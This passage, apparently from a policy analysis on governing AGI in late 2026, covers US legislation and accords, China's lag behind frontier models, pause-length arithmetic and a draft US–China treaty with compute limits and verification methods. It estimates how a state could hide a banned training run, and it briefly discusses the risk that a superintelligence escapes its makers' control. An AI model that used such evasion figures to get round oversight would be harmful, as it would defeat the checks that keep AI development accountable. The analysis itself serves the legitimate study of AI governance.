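| Inspection of data centres | Voluntary tests of models, and outside evaluators working inside Anthropic | A right of entry for allied inspectors |
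| Security against theft | Companies' own measures, and long experience of sharing secrets between allies | A common standard that outsiders check |
| A vote or veto for allies | Nothing | A treaty, and technology that makes it hard to ignore |
| Checks on the government that holds AGI | Ordinary courts, elections and legislatures | Rules written for AGI, and a way for allies to switch it off |

### Would Washington agree?

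The United States has started to put pressure on its own developers, but so far without much force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers AI in general despite its name. The companies are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, which are the five developers that use the most compute, and Nvidia, the main supplier of their chips. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

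The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each must have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there are no penalties for missing the deadline. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

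An auditor hired by the company can embarrass it but can't stop a training run. The accord could still become the basis for something stronger, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make it binding. The accord gives allied governments no role. While the companies and the task force are still settling the standards, those governments could ask for a small one, such as a right for AISI to see the audits of any model that a company sells in Britain.

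Amodei's November plan would go much further. In June he had asked for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block the release of dangerous models. He now proposes legislation that covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a government role in setting the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

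The faster a developer works, the more that wait slows it down. If a developer takes *T* days to build each new generation and then has to wait *d* days, its pace falls to *T* / (*T* + *d*) of what it was. With a 90-day wait, a company that needs 180 days per generation would slow down by a third. If AI cut the work to 30 days, the same wait would slow it by three-quarters. The rule would therefore have most effect when AI was improving itself fastest, which is when the rule's supporters most want to slow development. But a company could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of which counted as a "much stronger" model.

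David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He meant that Anthropic wants rules that favour itself. It is reasonable to suspect this of any company that drafts its own regulation, and audits cost a large developer proportionately less than a small one. The objection applies less to the speed limit, because the company with the strongest model would usually have to wait first, giving its rivals time to catch up. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says that the proposals got little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

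The most drastic bill in Congress is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. An individual who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and a company the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it American policy to prevent superintelligence worldwide through international agreements, export controls and coordination with allies.

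The bill defines superintelligence unusually broadly, as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, so it would ban AGI too. Unlike most of the proposed bans, it would give the United States the domestic law needed for its part in a worldwide halt to AGI. It is very unlikely to pass in this form. In November, according to the magazine Reason, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That ban is close to Amodei's speed limit, so a compromise between the two is conceivable.

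Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, and that Democratic leaders could push a bill through but might meet White House resistance. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so a strong law before then probably requires either his support or a crisis that changes many Republicans' minds.

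The president could do some of this without Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act lets him direct scarce materials to national defence, and that he might use it to send the necessary chips to a single government project. That would come close to banning rival projects, though lawyers dispute whether the Act gives him that much power. It would also give one government control of AGI, with no allied vote and little new oversight.

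The United States is therefore closer to restraining its own companies than to sharing power over them. Neither the accord nor the Sanders and Casar bill would give an ally a vote, and Amodei's five principles don't mention one. A treaty giving allies a vote would need the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president could promise a vote without the Senate, but the next president could withdraw it.

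## Could democracies control AGI without China's agreement?

An alliance that could halt every American developer still could not halt a Chinese one. It could try to manage without China's agreement by staying far enough ahead of Chinese developers to slow down when AI became dangerous. But in December 2026, the best public Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones.

### How far behind is China?

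China's estimated share of AI compute is 11% measured by electrical power and 5% measured by chip performance. The 5% estimate is the better guide to what Chinese companies can train at home. They also rent chips in other countries, and Epoch AI does not count those chips in its estimate of smuggling into China.

China may still be able to build AGI with a small share of the world's computing power. Europe 2031 forecasts that the world will have about 370 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2031 and that China will have about 15% of that, or 55 gigawatts. The whole world had 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Even if Chinese chips were still as inefficient as they are today, China would have roughly three-quarters as much computing power in 2031 as the whole world had at the start of 2026. The forecast may be too high, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia if it can't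 get foreign memory.

Chinese models are closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. Raschka measures the lag as the number of days since a public closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the company released its parameters on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed. Earlier Chinese models were further behind on release, Kimi K3 by 95 days and DeepSeek-R1 by 130. Three months is a fair summary for late 2026, but the figure changes with every release.

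Other tests show a longer lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. CAISI tested a different model in different ways, so its figure doesn't contradict Raschka's.

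The lag may also be longer for the skills that worry governments most. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Kimi K3 came third on a general index of AI models and was the closest that open models had come to the frontier since DeepSeek-R1. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it did significantly worse than the newest frontier models on cyber tests.

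All these comparisons use publicly available models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies hold back more than Chinese companies do, the real gap is wider than these comparisons show.

### What open release means for a club of democracies

An alliance of democracies can't keep AI to itself while the Chinese company Moonshot gives away a model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that is nearly as good as the alliance's own. If the alliance stopped all its own development, its citizens could still use and adapt that model and any better one Moonshot published later.

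Members could ban open-weight models at home. Mozilla reports that Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would keep Chinese models out of banks and hospitals, but it wouldn't remove copies from criminals' computers or affect other countries. It would also hurt smaller allies, because a free model is their best protection if the US cuts off access again.

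The Chinese government could end this openness at any time by telling developers to keep a new model's parameters secret, and it might do so if it thought the model was valuable to its army. This would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but AISI could no longer download Chinese models and test them. The allies would then know much less about the size of their lead at the time when they most needed to know it.

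### How long could a leader pause?

To use its lead for safety, the alliance would develop AI faster than China until it neared a dangerous capability, then pause development to work on the risks and resume before China caught up.

If the alliance is *L* months ahead and China advances at a fraction *r* of the pace at which the frontier had been moving, China will catch up after:

*P* = *L* / *r*

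With a three-month lead and China moving at full speed (*r* = 1), the alliance can pause for at most three months before China catches up. It can pause for longer only if chip controls slow China down. If China's compute stopped growing but its methods kept improving, *r* would be about 0.53, assuming the growth rates in the earlier example of a perfect chip embargo.

| Estimate of the lead | Longest pause if China keeps its pace | Longest pause if China's compute stops growing |
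|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Raschka, on Kimi K3.1 Pro's release) | 2 months | 4 months |
| 93 days (Raschka, 3 December) | 3 months | 6 months |
| 4.4 months (Mozilla) | 4 months | 8 months |
| 8 months (CAISI, April) | 8 months | 15 months |

The right-hand column overstates the effect of the chip controls, because smugglers and Chinese factories would still supply some new chips. It may also overstate how fast China could follow, because a company that is catching up can see which methods worked for the leader, and it would have nobody to copy if the leader stopped. But spies who stole the leader's model could end the lead in a day.

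The alliance could also try to widen the gap before pausing. If it raced ahead for a year while a perfect embargo held back China's compute, a three-month lead would grow to nearly nine months, and the alliance could then pause for about 16 months. But that year would bring it closer to the danger it wanted to avoid, and it would need to recognise the right moment to stop. Slowing down would also use up the lead. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model in research. If they did nothing else while they waited, the first wait would use up most of a three-month lead.

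Three months might be enough to fix a known fault, but probably not to solve a problem that researchers don't yet understand. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that even five years might not be enough. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause, if nobody enforced it elsewhere, might last a couple of years before a third country caught up. On those figures, China's agreement would make a pause about four times as long.

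There is a reasonable case for managing without China's agreement in the short term. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through strong chip controls and very strong security around its models. The United States could then control frontier development with domestic law. The chip controls have held up fairly well, but neither the security nor the law exists yet.

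### The trap in racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024) object more fundamentally to relying on a lead. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They start from two assumptions that supporters of a race usually make. One is that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed country. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves.

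If both assumptions are true, an American project threatens China's survival, and China has good reason to stop it. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or conceivably a limited nuclear strike against data centres and chip factories, hoping the conflict would stay contained. The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race. But supporters of the race assume that China does understand the stakes, and a project using gigawatts of electricity is hard to hide. If China thinks it can win, the American lead can't be very large.

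An alliance that relies on its lead over China could not pause for long if that lead were only three months, but a three-year lead might frighten Beijing into an attack. Allies that hosted the data centres or made the chips would be among the obvious targets.

Katzke and Futerman add two more dangers. A system that could defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and a race gives them less time to learn how to control it. Even if they did control it, the few people in charge would have more power than courts and elections could easily restrain, so a democracy that won the race might stop being one.

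They conclude that governments face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if the other does. This is the problem of assurance that arose when Britain considered leading by example. With the same invented values, a government gets 10 from mutual restraint, 8 from racing alone, 4 if both race and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *q*, it should do the same when:

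10*q* > 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*)

This is true when *q* is above two-thirds. The two governments don't have to like each other, but each has to be fairly confident that it would catch the other cheating, and verification can provide that confidence.

The argument depends on how quickly AI strengthens armies. If the improvement is gradual, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also has less reason to race. The argument also depends on how much governments value winning. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence may want to win so much that no amount of trust will persuade it to stop. Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI, which would make verification easier. This was doubtful when they wrote it and looks wrong in late 2026, since the leading AI companies train their most powerful models to sell to the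 public.

### Why some people distrust any deal with Beijing

Amodei wrote in September that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world, as The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reported. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) notes that the essay calling for a slowdown also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. The two requests are consistent if the controls are meant to make a slowdown safe. Someone who thinks an authoritarian superintelligence would be nearly as bad as an uncontrolled one will want to keep the lead as insurance, whatever Beijing promises.

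The sceptics have some historical support, since the Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme while belonging to the treaty that banned it. China's government also controls the country's press and courts, so a Chinese engineer would have fewer ways to expose cheating than an American one.

This is a strong argument against an agreement based on promises, but a weaker one against an agreement with inspections, because without an agreement China can develop AGI legally and without inspectors. An agreement would have to make cheating slower or riskier than open development is today, and it could do that without catching every cheat. The sceptics' best remaining point is that the United States would give up its lead and couldn't quickly rebuild it if the deal collapsed. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan surrenders this lead.

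### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California have drafted text that such a deal might use. The treaty targets superintelligence, but would stop development before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research. It would last until researchers had solved the main safety problems, which might take decades.

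The main limits apply to the number of calculations used in training.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² | Free |
| Owning a linked group of chips equal to more than 16 H100s | Allowed only at a declared site open to inspectors |

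These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so the treaty would ban training it again. Forethought's draft treaty for an allied project sets the limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods produce more capable models from the same number of calculations. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that already exceeded the limit in mid-2025, many of which can't be recalled, but they couldn't retrain them heavily. The treaty could also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

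The limit on chips supports the limit on training because someone with an unmonitored cluster could break the ban only very slowly. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity take about a week to perform 10²² calculations, and would take about two years to reach 10²⁴.

A larger secret cluster would be much faster. About 325 H100s, running at 40% of their maximum speed, could perform 10²⁴ calculations in 90 days and would cost about $10 million. The resulting model would probably be weaker than some that people can already download. A run of 10²⁷ calculations would take 325,000 chips over the same period, and that many chips would be much harder to hide.

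The margin would shrink as training methods improved. If they became three times as efficient each year, about 12,000 chips could do the same job after three years. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. This is its most controversial feature, because it would make some mathematics and computer science research illegal. Scher and colleagues say they dislike it too, but point out that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two years of ordinary progress. Without limits on research, people might eventually be able to train dangerous models on home computers.

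### Who would be in charge?

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could act only if both agreed. A technical body would keep the chip register, approve training methods and propose changes to the limits. Its director could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Members would have 120 days to register their chips and move large groups of them to declared sites. After that, they would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

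The Council would also approve surprise inspections. Since its decisions need consensus, negotiators would have to make sure that neither power could veto an inspection of its own sites.

Members would first enforce the agreement by banning AI chip exports to countries outside it. They could then impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, act to disrupt a dangerous project. These threats would work against most countries, but not against China or the United States. The only real penalty either would face for cheating is that the other would start building again. Because both would keep their chips, they could restart quickly, so each would need to detect the other's cheating early.

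Britain would have no vote at first. The draft allows for adding countries with great power or "specific leverage over AI development", and it recognises that permanent members of the UN Security Council, such as Britain, will join only if it suits them. The Netherlands arguably has a better claim to a seat, because ASML's machines would give it influence over the supply of chips. The Council could also invite selected countries to join its debates and see sensitive information. Britain might earn an invitation by lending AISI's testers to the technical body.

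Britain would give up some independence by joining the plan. Any training run above 10²² calculations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site, so a Chinese official could block a large research project in Cambridge, but a British official could not block one in Shanghai. Britain would also have to let inspectors into the government's AI supercomputers, and into any university laboratory with three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building. But if it stayed out, it would lose all access to new AI chips. For a British minister who wants a worldwide halt, this is still the most complete plan available, because it restrains the two countries that matter most.

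### How would each side catch the other cheating?

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what those chips are doing. Finding them is the easier task.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and sales records | New chips that disappear between the factory and a declared site | Chips that someone bought or smuggled earlier | Could start now, but tracing old chips would take longer |
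| Inspections and cameras | Declared chips that leave a site | Undeclared sites | Could start as soon as governments let inspectors in |
| Location checks built into chips | Chips that have moved far away | Old chips without the feature, and chips whose secret key someone has stolen | Needs new or modified chips that resist tampering better |
| Accounts of chip use | Working hours that an operator can't explain | Small runs hidden in the unexplained hours | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
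| Limits on network speed | Attempts to link many groups of chips for one training run | Runs small enough for a single group | Probably needs only small changes to existing equipment |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Work that differs from what the operator declared | Chips without the processor | Under two years to design and test one version, by a 2024 estimate |
| Satellites, power records and spying | Large secret data centres | Small sites among ordinary buildings | In use already |
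| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and banned research | Projects whose staff are loyal, isolated or afraid | Could start now |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a trusted server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its message, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. This would show that a chip registered in Singapore hadn't gone to Beijing, but not which building it was in. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place.

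Accounting for how companies use chips is much harder. A banned run of 10²⁴ calculations takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s working at 40% of their maximum speed. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, so its operator would have to account for about 97% of them to rule out a single violation. With 100,000 chips, the figure rises to 99.7%. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work to verify it. The inspectors would need a computer that neither government could use to steal the other's secrets, a requirement Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

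Limiting network speed avoids some of these problems. Chips exchange huge amounts of data when training a large model, whereas a chatbot's answers are only text. Inspectors could let chips exchange data quickly within groups of 128 but only slowly with anything outside their group. The operator could still serve customers without showing inspectors its code, but it couldn't easily combine groups for a large training run. One group could still perform 10²⁴ calculations in less than eight months, so inspectors would need other checks too. New training methods that send less data between chips would also make the speed limit less effective.

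Forbidden research needs few chips, so people may be the best source of evidence about it. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it. Inspectors could interview them, and intelligence agencies could notice if many of them stopped publishing or moved to the same town. Neither method is certain to work, but a government planning to cheat would have to worry about every method of detection at once. If registers, satellites and informants each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a secret project within a year, there would be a 66% chance that at least one of them would expose it.

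In 2024 Scher and Thiergart concluded that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even at short notice, although most of the methods still needed years of research. Physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector in a data centre can count chips that no remote system can yet track reliably. The obstacle is therefore largely political, because governments that wanted an agreement soon would have to let a rival's inspectors into their most valuable data centres.

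### China's position in 2026

The Chinese government says it wants international cooperation on AI safety, but it has not endorsed a halt. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and called for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Stan reports that Beijing also compared Amodei's plan to a Cold War script. Amodei's essay asked China's rivals to slow down together while cutting off China's supply of chips, so Beijing's response is understandable and doesn't show how it would respond to an offer that treated China and its rivals alike.

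Beijing was more cooperative towards Washington itself. After Trump and Xi met in the United States later that month, China's foreign ministry said that the two leaders had discussed AI in depth and that all parties could "seek consensus", as ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said their countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and make sure AI always remains under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", his name for AI. But at a summit of Pacific leaders the same day, he promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate it (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*).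 He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

Judging by these statements, Washington is at least as much of an obstacle to a binding agreement as Beijing. Xi's words are close to the human-control guardrail in Britain's Manchester Compact, so Burnham may find China's signature easier to get than America's. But Xi gave up nothing by saying them. A country that is behind also has more to gain from a general slowdown than the country in the lead, and American negotiators will suspect that this is why China wants one. Accepting inspectors or a limit on its own companies would be a better test of China's commitment, but Xi offered neither in Shenzhen.

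The meeting may have produced a small step towards cooperation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, though Xinhua's account doesn't mention this. The American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of chips abroad took effect the same day, which is unlikely to have helped. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and these guardrails could lead to those. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Negotiators could begin without one by agreeing to tell each other about every training run above a set number of calculations.
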